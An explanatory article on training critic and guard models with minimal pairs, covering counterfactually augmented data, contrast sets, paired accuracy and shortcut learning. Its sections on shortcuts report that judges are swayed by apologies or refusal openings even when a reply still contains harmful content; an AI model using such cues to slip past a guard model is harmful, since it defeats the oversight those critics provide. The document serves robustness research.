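# Minimal-pair training data for critic models: rejected and corrected outputs that differ only in the violation

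## Critics, rules and paired outputs

A critic is a model trained to judge whether another model's output breaks a stated rule. Some critics screen replies before a user sees them or approve individual steps of a software agent. Others point out mistakes to human reviewers. Critics are also called judges or guard models. Reward models, which score outputs so that another model can train on the scores, are closely related.

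A violation is the part of an output that breaks the rule. One way to train a critic is to show it pairs of outputs, each with a rejected output that contains the violation and a corrected output that does not. If the two are meant to differ only in the violation, they form a minimal pair. When two texts differ in a single phrase and only one of them breaks the rule, that phrase must be what breaks it. A critic trained on thousands of such pairs should therefore learn to focus on the violation, though it is harder to say whether it does.

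### What a critic reads and what it returns

Suppose a ticket seller allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks for a refund on a ticket bought 40 days ago, and the seller's chatbot answers that the ticket "qualifies for a refund". A critic can't detect the mistake from the reply alone. It also needs the request, which shows that the ticket was bought 40 days ago, and the rule, which sets the 30-day limit.

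Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, write this down for agents that use tools. Their policy is an ordered list of rules, each with an identifier, and the critic reads it together with a record of what the user asked, what the agent did and what the tools returned. The correct answer is the set of identifiers whose rules the record shows to be broken:

S*(p, c) = { ℓᵢ : the record c supports a violation of rule rᵢ in policy p }

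The critic writes a short analysis and then lists the identifiers of the violated rules, or "NR" if there are none. An identifier has no meaning outside its own policy, so the critic cannot memorise that rule 3 is about refunds. A rule's wording also matters. If an agent tries to delete a file and the tool returns an error, the agent has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not one against completing them.

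Other critics return less, or something different. The simplest output is a verdict, "violation" or "no violation". A score also indicates degree. Some critics also give a location. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to review code. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a passage it quotes from the answer. For the refund reply, a full output would be the verdict "violation", the phrase "qualifies for a refund", the 30-day rule, and a sentence saying that the customer is ten days too late.

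The fuller formats are attractive because a bare verdict can be right for a bad reason. A second guard-model paper called *AdaGuard* (2026), subtitled *Enhancing Safety and Policy Compliance with Reasoning-Enabled LLM-As-A-Judge Guardrails*, uses a rubric that also scores the critic's reasoning. One item covers whether the model names the specific element that decides the case, and full marks require it to separate that element from irrelevant aspects of the input. However, a good explanation is weak evidence about what produced the verdict. Feng and colleagues reward their model for the correct list of rules without checking the analysis for factual accuracy, and they are careful not to treat the analysis as an account of the model's internal computation.

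### Judging one output or comparing two

A pointwise critic judges one output alone. A pairwise critic reads two outputs for the same request and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, give the two forms as functions, where x is the request and y an output:

pointwise: R(x, y) → a score from 1 to 7

pairwise: R(x, y₁, y₂) → y₁, y₂ or tie

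The pointwise task is harder in one respect, because the critic has to distinguish compliance from violation, while a pairwise critic only has to rank the replies. If both replies break the refund rule, a pairwise critic may correctly prefer the less bad one, but the seller still has no reply it can send. A critic that guards a live chatbot usually receives only one reply, so it has to work pointwise, however it was trained.

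Comparison also magnifies small differences, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi and colleagues had four general-purpose models judge pairs of replies from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. They then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and had the models judge again. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, and pointwise scores flipped in about 9%. In a second test, both replies followed the same formatting instructions, so the right answer was a tie. Pointwise scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2 to 7% of cases. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, prompted rather than trained as critics, so the percentages may not carry over to a trained critic of 2026. The mechanism plausibly does, because a model that has to name a winner will find some difference to base its choice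 on.

A minimal pair can train either kind of critic, because its two outputs can enter the training set as separate examples with opposite labels or as a single comparison.

### Shortcuts in ordinary labelled data

Most training data for critics consists of individually labelled replies to many different requests, rather than pairs. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* that labelled responses to different queries "differ along many dimensions at once", so the labels do not show which difference decided them. In a few thousand logged refund conversations, for example, the replies that wrongly grant a refund are probably short and cheerful, while those that rightly deny one are probably longer and apologetic. A critic that had only learned to pass apologetic replies would do well on that data.

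Apology here is an incidental feature, meaning that it does not determine whether the text breaks the rule. Length, tone, formatting and stock phrases are other incidental features. A decision rule that relies on such features and still scores well on the training data is a shortcut. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

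Agreement with human labels does not show whether a judge relies on a shortcut. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A judge could agree with the annotators by recognising either safety or apologies, and the dataset cannot distinguish the two. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested for this by adding an apology to the start of a reply, changing nothing else, and asking eleven models which version was safer. In one example, the altered reply opened with a refusal but still included the full set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. Nine of the eleven models favoured the apologetic version, by net margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and only Command R Plus stayed close to zero. The effect was much smaller when the two replies came from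 different models and so differed in substance, with shifts of around 6% in the win rate. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier.

The cue also appears in current preference data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) call a correlation spurious when knowing an attribute changes the label's probability, P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), and they search datasets automatically for such surface attributes. In the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the odds of a reply being preferred were 25.5 times higher if it contained apologetic language, and 89% of the replies with such language were preferred. For negation words such as "cannot" or "unable", the figures were 10.2 and 67%. Refusing is often the compliant response in safety data, so a word like "cannot" is some evidence of compliance there. But a reply can contain the word and still break the rule, as the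 chemtrail example did.

A model may or may not learn to rely on a cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They edited out each cue without changing the correct label, then measured whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The cue with the highest odds ratio, about 10, had no detectable effect on either model, though that test used only 27 edited examples.

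The situation looks worse for data about written rules. For *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained bag-of-words models, which use the words in a case but not their order, on seven public compliance benchmarks without showing them the policy. On four of the seven, the best such model reached an AUROC of roughly 0.90 or more, and on DynaBench it reached 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random violating case above a random compliant one; guessing gives 0.5.) Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to how the data was made. When someone chooses the label first and then writes text to fit it, the label leaks into the vocabulary. This is a concern for minimal pairs, because most are made by writing violations to order.

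Listing the known cues and correcting for each has two drawbacks. *DynaCF* (2026) names the usual cues in reward models (length, formatting, confidence markers, template-like phrases) and criticizes many existing remedies for depending on a list fixed in advance. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models also rely on several correlated features at once, so penalizing one tends to push the model towards the others. A penalty on length, for instance, is most likely to increase reliance on flattery and expressed confidence. A minimal pair is meant to hold all of these features fixed together, including those nobody has thought of.

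### The refund pair

The rejected output is the chatbot's reply, "Thanks for getting in touch. Your ticket qualifies for a refund." The corrected output is "Thanks for getting in touch. Your ticket does not qualify for a refund." Both answer the same customer under the same rule, with the same greeting and tone. Editing an example until its correct label flips is an older practice in language research, where the edited copies are called counterfactually augmented data when they are for training and contrast sets when they are for testing.

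The topic cannot explain why one reply fails and the other passes, because both are about refunds. Nor can politeness. In a training set made entirely of such pairs, any feature that both members share occurs equally often in rejected and corrected outputs, so the probability of a violation given that feature is exactly one half. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that this should hold for every single word in a language-understanding task:

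p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

The word "amazing" in a film review often accompanies praise, but it can also be sarcastic or negated, so a model that understands the review will not judge it by that word alone. In a minimal pair, everything outside the edit appears in both the rejected and the corrected output, so a critic cannot use it to tell them apart.

The corrected reply is two words longer than the rejected one. That difference is almost useless to a pointwise critic if replies to different customers vary in length by dozens of words. But if every correction inserts "does not", a pairwise critic can be right every time by choosing the longer reply.

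Minimal pairs don't prevent a critic from learning a shortcut based on the edited words themselves. Suppose a dataset holds a thousand pairs, all about tickets past the 30-day limit, so every rejected reply grants a refund and every corrected reply denies it. If the word "not" appears in every corrected reply and no rejected one, a critic can get a perfect score by searching for "not", without comparing the ticket's age with the 30-day limit. When a customer has a 20-day-old ticket, that critic would pass a reply wrongly saying the ticket does not qualify and flag one correctly granting the refund.

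*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test in which a model reads a reason and a claim, then picks which of two unstated assumptions connects them. Crowdworkers wrote the wrong assumption first and then turned it into the right one with "minimal modifications". One of the 1,970 items offers "milk is similar to marijuana" and "milk is not marijuana". *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found that "not" appeared in only one of the two options in 64% of the items, and that in those items the option with "not" was right 61% of the time. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained humans. With the reason and the claim removed, which left no argument to understand, BERT still scored 71%.

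Niven and Kao then added a copy of each test item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every word appeared equally often on the right and the wrong side. BERT's best score fell to 53%, where chance is 50%. BERT is a small model by present standards, and a modern one would do far better on the arguments, but the problem with the data still applies. People who were trying to change as little as possible left several words that a model could use to tell which text they had corrected, and "not" was only the strongest. The cue in the imagined refund data is far stronger than any of these.

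Real pairs for critics can also be much less minimal than the refund pair. Zangooei and colleagues have a language model write the second member of each pair, and they describe the two responses as differing only in whether they meet the criterion, with style and length held fixed. Their worked example is a request for advice on pickpocketing. The violating reply gives advice in 33 words. The compliant reply is 48 words long, opens with "I cannot and will not", and closes by offering help with something else. Refusal openings and closing offers of other help are among the features that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added to replies to test whether they would mislead judges. One example can't characterise the dataset, but it shows how hard it is to correct a reply without replacing nearly all of it when the reply should never have been given.

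A small edit does not force a critic to learn the violation. The two replies share much of their text, which can't help the critic tell them apart, so it must rely on the edited phrase. It can do this in at least two ways. It can work out what the phrase claims and check the claim against the purchase date and the 30-day limit. A critic that does this would reverse both verdicts on the same replies if the limit changed to 60 days. Alternatively, it can learn which phrases the people or models who made the corrections tend to use. Both methods score 100% on the thousand refund pairs.

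## Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets

Around 2019, NLP researchers found the same ambiguity in ordinary text classifiers and responded by editing examples. Examples edited for training are called counterfactually augmented data (CAD), and those edited for testing are called contrast sets. Keeping the two separate matters because a model trained on one person's edits may pass a test written by the same person by recognising their editing habits.

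### Editing examples for training

For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to edit examples instead of labelling them. The examples came from two standard tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model classifies a film review as positive or negative. In natural language inference, it classifies a premise and a hypothesis by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

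For the first task, they took about 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive, and gave each to two workers. The workers had to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, while others put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% (mostly spam or reviews whose sentiment had not changed) and kept one revision per review at random. This left 2,440 pairs, of which 1,707 were for training and 488 for testing. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25%. Many different small edits can evidently flip a text's label, and which one ends up in the data depends on the editor.

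For natural language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to make each of the two other labels correct, leaving the other sentence unchanged. Three different workers then checked each new label, and the researchers settled disagreements. Discarding about 9% of the data left 9,064 revised examples. The whole study cost $10,778.

They then trained five sentiment models. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes use only word frequencies. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads the text in both directions, and the ELMo model adds word representations learned from a larger body of text. BERT had the most extensive prior training. Each cell below gives per cent accuracy on the original test reviews, then on the revised ones.

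| Model | Trained on originals | Trained on revisions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 58.3 / 91.2 | 83.7 / 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 86.1 / 91.2 |
| ELMo | 81.9 / 66.7 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 81.7 / 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews had 79.3% accuracy on originals but only 55.7% on minimally rewritten reviews, not far above guessing. When trained only on revisions, it did poorly on originals instead. Training on both recovered most of the lost accuracy. The extra data does not explain this, because with the same number of examples, all of them originals, the Bi-LSTM still scored only 59.6% on revised reviews. BERT trained only on originals lost just five points on the revisions, perhaps because its pretraining had already made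 it less reliant on many of the shortcuts.

The SVM's word weights show part of what changed. When trained on the original reviews, the SVM gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror" a negative one. Workers who turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one had no reason to change the genre, so "horror" was associated with praise in the revised reviews. In the combined data, the two associations cancelled out and "horror" lost its weight.

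The edits also left traces. Most of the models trained on both original and revised reviews classified the revised ones more accurately, probably because the workers used blunter language than the reviewers. "Great", "best" and "amazing" were among the words they inserted most often to make a review positive. BERT could distinguish revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. That did little harm here because the originals and the revisions were each half positive and half negative. But in critic data where every corrected output is a revision of a rejected one, any trace of editing would indicate the verdict.

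BERT did much worse on inference. Trained on 1,670 original pairs, it scored 72.2% on original test pairs and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise, where guessing gives about 33%. Even when trained on 500,000 original pairs, it scored only 54.3% on the revised premises, compared with 90.4% on the originals. The likely reason is that the hypotheses in this dataset contain clues to their labels. A Bi-LSTM that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on original pairs. On pairs where workers had kept the hypothesis but edited the premise to change the label, the same model scored 15.4%, well below chance.

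Adding the revised pairs to training raised BERT's score on revised premises to 64.6%, compared with 44.6% for the same number of originals, but lowered its score on the original test by about four points. Inference is closer to a critic's task than sentiment classification is, because it also involves checking one text against another. For a critic, the equivalent of editing the premise would be keeping the reply and changing the refund limit it is checked against.

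### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied small edits to test data. A test set usually comes from the same process as the training set, so it has the same gaps, and a shortcut that works on one works on the other. Filling every gap is impossible. They proposed to take individual test examples and examine the region immediately around each. For an example x with label y, they define:

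local decision boundary around x: {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d is a distance between texts, ε is a small limit, and y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set is a sample from this region, usually chosen so that y′ differs from y. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly, including the original.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance between two texts, and Gardner and colleagues relied on expert judgement. Researchers who knew the datasets well, often their creators, wrote the edits, typically in one to three minutes each. They didn't look at a model's answers while writing, because editors who see where a model fails tend to tailor their edits to that model's quirks. This separates contrast sets from adversarial examples, which change a model's answer but not the correct label.

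They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each. Six of the datasets appear here. Scores are percentages, except that the first two columns for DROP are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of a review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
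| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions on a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: numerical questions on a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English: what does a prepositional phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers tested themselves on edits that others had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, and the largest drop was 6.8 points on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset.

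The grammar test produced the clearest failure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" describes the talks, but if the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs, because it nearly always attached "with" to the same word regardless of what followed.

A low score on a contrast set is more informative than a high one, because it shows that the model gets some nearby cases wrong, while a high score shows only that the model handles the few edits someone thought to write. Gardner and colleagues also advise against training on examples from the same editing process, which could teach the model new shortcuts. A model trained on Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews could use such shortcuts on their revised test reviews, since the same pool of workers edited both.

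Experts re-edited the same IMDb test reviews as the crowdworkers, so the scores give some idea of how much the editor matters. A BERT model trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 88.3% on the crowdworkers' versions, and one with the same set-up scored 84.2% on the experts'. Later results suggest that models trained on the crowd's edits learn more than the crowd's habits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) added those edits to the training data of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 97.3% on the crowd's test edits, and from 86.9% to 95.2% on the experts'. Both groups rewrote the same film reviews, though, so they may have used many of the same words.

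### Paired accuracy

When each contrast set contains one original and one edit, consistency is the same as paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model judges both members correctly. Two models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ in paired accuracy.

Suppose a critic judges 100 refund pairs and is right on 80 of the rejected replies and 80 of the corrected ones. It has made 20 mistakes on each side. If the mistakes fall in the same 20 pairs, the other 80 pairs are entirely correct and paired accuracy is 80%. If they fall in different pairs, they spoil 40, and paired accuracy is 60%. For accuracies a and b on the two sides, the limits are:

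max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ paired accuracy ≤ min(a, b)

A critic with 80% accuracy on each side would have a paired accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if its mistakes on the two sides were independent. A critic that guesses at random has a paired accuracy of 25%. One that ignores the edited phrase gives both replies the same verdict, so its ordinary accuracy is 50% and its paired accuracy is zero.

The two ends of the range correspond to different faults. If a critic has only two possible verdicts and gets exactly one member of a pair right, it must have given both members the same verdict. At 60%, the critic therefore failed to respond to the edit in 40 pairs. At 80%, it changed its verdict with every edit but got both verdicts wrong in 20 pairs.

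The higher score is therefore not always more reassuring. If 20 of the 100 customers have tickets still inside the 30-day limit, the critic that passes any reply containing "not" gets both replies right for the other 80 customers and both wrong for these 20. Its paired accuracy is 80%, the highest possible for a critic with 80% ordinary accuracy, even though it doesn't use the date. Paired accuracy exposes a critic that relies on what the two replies share, but to expose one that relies on the edited words, the test has to include cases where the same words call for the opposite verdict.

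BERT's consistency on IMDb was about as low as its accuracies allowed. Accuracies of 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones imply a minimum consistency of 78.0%, and the reported figure was 77.8%, a small discrepancy. Nearly all the failures must have been reviews where BERT gave the original and the edit the same label. Consistency scores from different datasets are harder to compare, because larger sets offer more chances to fail, and BoolQ has almost five edits per original while IMDb has one. For a set of three with 80% accuracy on each member, consistency can range from 40% to 80%.

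Paired accuracy can also separate models with the same ordinary accuracy. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built 163 pairs to test misogyny detectors on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One sentence in a pair might report that a woman was called a slur, while the other says that calling a woman by that slur is wrong. A learned word list and a naive Bayes model both had an accuracy of 76.7% on the paired sentences plus 90 unpaired neutral ones, but their paired accuracies were 62.6% and 52.8%. A frontier language model got everything right, so this test can no longer distinguish between strong models.

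Harder tests can still expose inconsistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and several reformulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the families. Enabling reasoning raised consistency to 85.4%. Some reformulations, such as a change to the passive voice, preserve the meaning, so the score combines sensitivity to real changes with stability under irrelevant ones.

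### Language models take over the editing

Gardner and colleagues thought label-changing edits were poorly suited to automation, because a program that made them would usually need to be able to do the task already. By 2022, language models were good enough for several groups to try automating them.

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) built *CORE* because they worried that both people and models rely on a few easy edits, such as inserting "not" or swapping a word for its opposite. The system first searches a large text collection for passages that resemble the original example but carry the opposite label. It then gives GPT-3 the example, keywords from those passages, four demonstrations and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had written for their workers. A classifier trained with the resulting reviews scored 90.8% on SST-2, a different set of film reviews, compared with 88.2%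 with the human edits and 84.6% with neither. On the expert contrast sets, the human edits did better, with 86.7% compared with 84.6%. In a manual check of 100 examples for each task, about 40% of the labels were wrong, and at that rate about 40% of the "corrected" outputs in a critic's training data would still break the rule.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, dealt with bad edits by producing too many and filtering them. GPT-3 rewrote one phrase of an inference premise at a time. Automatic rules removed edits that relied on common negation words, and a separate inference model kept those that made the target label much more probable:

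Δ = p(new label | edited premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | original premise, hypothesis)

Human annotators judged that 83.1% of the surviving DISCO edits had the intended label, about the same as the 82.6% for Kaushik and colleagues' human edits. RoBERTa trained on 100,000 ordinary examples had a paired accuracy of 59.1% on the human-edited pairs. Adding about 65,000 DISCO examples raised it to 64.1%, while adding 8,330 human examples, about an eighth as many, raised it to 63.6%. On pairs built from a harder subset of the original data, DISCO's lead was larger, at 60.3% to 54.1%.

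Howard and colleagues questioned whether edits should be minimal, arguing that swapping single words produces stilted text with little variety and often fails to change the label. One earlier method tried to make a positive review of a video game negative by changing "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" in "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast", which left the reviewer just as keen to buy the game. NeuroCounterfactuals instead keeps the things a review mentions, here the Dreamcast and the PS2, and uses a version of GPT-2 trained on text of the opposite sentiment to write new text around them. Its rewrite ended with the reviewer unable to recommend the game.

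The larger edits helped on unfamiliar material. On Amazon product reviews, RoBERTa scored 90.4% without edited data, 90.0% and 90.9% with two automatic minimal-edit methods, 92.0% with the human edits and 92.3% with NeuroCounterfactuals. On the expert contrast sets, however, the best NeuroCounterfactuals version scored 90.9%, compared with 95.2% for the human edits.

Howard and colleagues' other experiments suggest that edits can be too large. When they compared closer and looser versions of their own rewrites, the closer ones did better on both the contrast sets and the Amazon reviews. Dropping the requirement to keep the original's concepts reduced accuracy on nearly every test. They concluded that the best edit is larger than a word swap but still recognisably a version of the original. In a check of 50 rewrites, only about half had changed sentiment. Larger edits pose a further problem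 for a critic, because each additional changed word is another feature that may distinguish the rejected output from the corrected one. The experiments measured accuracy on new reviews, so they don't show whether the classifiers relied less on such features.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long obsolete, and current models can produce edits with simpler methods. *SALAD* (2025), for example, replaces the earlier pipelines with a simple prompt. Checking edits before using them, as DISCO does, still helps. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a classifier scored 62.8 on edited test pairs without augmentation, 68.7 after training on edits from a prompt alone, and 74.6 after training on validated edits.

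In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits the text, a classifier labels the result, and the model tries again with feedback until the classifier's label flips. Compared with earlier methods, this raised the flip rate by 78.8% in relative terms and reduced similarity to the original by about 5%. However, the classifier's label can flip even when the correct label hasn't changed.

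That weakness may explain why training on iFlip's edits helped on film reviews but hurt on inference. On human-edited film reviews, a model trained with iFlip's best edits scored 90.9%, compared with 91.3% for human edits and 50.1% for no edits. On inference pairs with human-edited premises, a model trained with human edits scored 50.9% and one trained without edits scored 33.4%, while models trained with edits from any version of iFlip scored lower still. A small open model, OLMo2-7B, wrote the iFlip edits in this comparison, and a stronger editor might do better. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) also reports that training on model-written edits made English inference models less robust.

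Using a model to check the pairs creates a separate problem when the pairs are for testing. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined this with pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in English and Quebec French. If the validating model and the model under test share mistaken preferences, validation removes the pairs that would have exposed them. A contrast set for critics could have the same bias if another language model decided which pairs to keep.

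## When small edits remove incidental features and when they fail

Suppose a company collects 100 replies from its chatbot, 50 that break the refund rule and 50 that comply. The chatbot tends to apologise for the customer's trouble before wrongly granting a refund, so an apology appears in 45 of the violating replies and only 5 of the compliant ones. A critic that flags every apology and passes everything else classifies 90 of the 100 replies correctly.

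Now give every reply a twin with the opposite label, leaving the apology, or its absence, as it was.

| | Violating replies with an apology | Compliant replies with an apology | Chance that an apology marks a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Twins | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Both together | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In the combined data an apology carries no information about the verdict. The same goes for every other feature the editors leave alone.

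The balance depends on the ratio of twins to originals. The twins alone reverse the cue, as happened with "horror" in the revised film reviews. With three twins for each original, 30% of apologetic replies would contain a violation. The balance also depends on the editors. If they drop the apology from 15 of the 45 apologetic replies they correct, 59% of apologetic replies would contain a violation with one twin for each original.

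### Why a critic relies on an incidental feature at all

The original data also contains the features that decide the verdict, so it isn't obvious why a model would give any weight to apologies. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, answer this with a small linear model:

x₁ = b·z + noise

x₂ = c·z + noise

y = a·x₁ + noise

Here y is the label, x₁ is the feature that causes it, x₂ is an incidental feature, and z is a hidden factor that affects both features. In the refund data, x₁ could be how clearly the reply grants an undeserved refund, x₂ how apologetic it is, and z how upset the customer was. A linear regression on this data gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ a weight of zero because, although the two features are correlated, x₂ doesn't improve the prediction once x₁ is included.

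This changes if the model sees x₁ only through measurement noise. Set a, b and c to 1, give z and the noise in each feature a variance of 1, and let s be the variance of the measurement noise. The formulas then reduce to:

weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)

weight on x₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

With no measurement noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. They are equal at s = 3 and approach 0 and one half as s grows without limit. When x₁ is noisy, adding noise to x₂ moves the model back towards x₁.

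People reading a review don't face literal measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a model trained on limited data represents the causal feature imperfectly, which has a similar effect. That seems plausible for critics, since an apology is easier to recognise than an undeserved refund, which requires comparing dates.

Editing breaks the link between x₂ and the label, because each text now appears with both values of x₁ while x₂ stays the same. The regression then gives x₂ no weight, even if x₁ is noisy. The same holds when the label comes first and shapes the text, as when someone is asked to write a violation. Without editing, a model would then give x₂ some weight even if there were no measurement noise, and editing removes that weight.

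If the words that editors change correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should reduce accuracy most on unfamiliar material. Replacing the other words should improve accuracy there, or at least reduce it less. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words of each kind in film reviews, training classifiers on the result, and measuring accuracy on intact film reviews and on Yelp reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced all the words of each kind.

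| Model | Edited words replaced: film / Yelp | Other words replaced: film / Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | −11 / −28.7 | −10 / +1.5 |
| BERT | −18.4 / −31.4 | −16.1 / −13.6 |

Losing the edited words hurt performance much more on Yelp than on film reviews, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that scrambling all the other words will improve performance on Yelp, but this held less reliably. The SVM gained slightly, but BERT lost 13.6 points. When trained on a second set of film reviews, where annotators had highlighted the relevant words instead of editing them, Longformer (a model for long texts) gained 3.9 points on Yelp and the SVM lost 14.6. The pattern disappeared when the important words were identified using a model's attention or gradients.

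Human edits did better in a more direct comparison on sentiment. BERT was trained on 3,400 reviews, either originals with human edits or originals alone. It scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews with the human edits and 80.0% without them. On Yelp the scores were 86.6% and 84.3%, and on Twitter posts 82.8% and 72.6%. Four automatic methods for reversing a review's sentiment did worse than the human edits on all three test sets.

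### Edits that change only some of what matters

That linear model has a single causal feature, but most rules can be broken in more than one way. For example, a reply can break a rule against pressuring customers to buy an upgrade by creating false urgency ("only two seats left") or by making the customer feel guilty, and violating replies often do some of both. An editor can make many of these replies comply by removing the urgency and leaving some mild guilt. If every editor does this, guilt appears equally often in rejected and corrected outputs, just as the apology did, and the critic learns to ignore it.

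Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work out the consequences for a linear classifier trained with squared error. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature has an average of y·μ and a variance of 1. An edit moves a feature to the average of the opposite class. The decisive features have a combined strength of 1 (the sum of their μ²), and so do the incidental ones. If a is the part of the decisive strength that belongs to the edited features, the learned weights are:

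no edits: μ/3 on every feature, including the incidental ones

edits to every decisive feature: μ/2 on each of them, 0 on the incidental ones

edits to some decisive features: μ/(1 + a) on those, 0 on everything else

Suppose guilt accounts for 80% of the decisive strength and urgency for 20%, and apology is the incidental feature. The last column shows the error, measured as the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's score on new data where apologies are no longer correlated with violations.

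| Training data | Weight on urgency | Weight on guilt | Weight on apology | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| Edits to both | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to urgency only | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Edits to guilt only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.056 |

Editing both features recovers the ideal classifier. Editing only urgency also removes the apology cue, but it doubles the error because the classifier can no longer detect the more common form of pressure. In general, the error is (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) after incomplete edits and 1/6 with no edits. Incomplete edits therefore increase the error when a is below one half. Joshi and He give the threshold as 0.767, but their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited decisive features.

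They then looked for the same effect in the inference pairs that crowdworkers had edited for the original CAD study. They sorted the edits by type, such as swapping a word, inserting words, rephrasing a passage or adding a negation. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and the baseline had the same number of examples without edits. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on test pairs of each type.

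| Trained on | Word swaps | Insertions | Rephrasings | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
| Rephrasings | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points and lowered it on negations by fourteen. Training on rephrasings transferred better to other types of edit, probably because rephrasing is a broad category that overlaps with them. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, accuracy improved on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from a wider range of texts.

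The damage mostly disappeared when edits made up a tenth of a training set of 7,000 examples. On BoolQ, where edits were about 7% of the training data, word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. A critic's developers could limit the harm from narrow edits by mixing them with many ordinary labelled replies, though this also weakens the edits' intended balancing effect.

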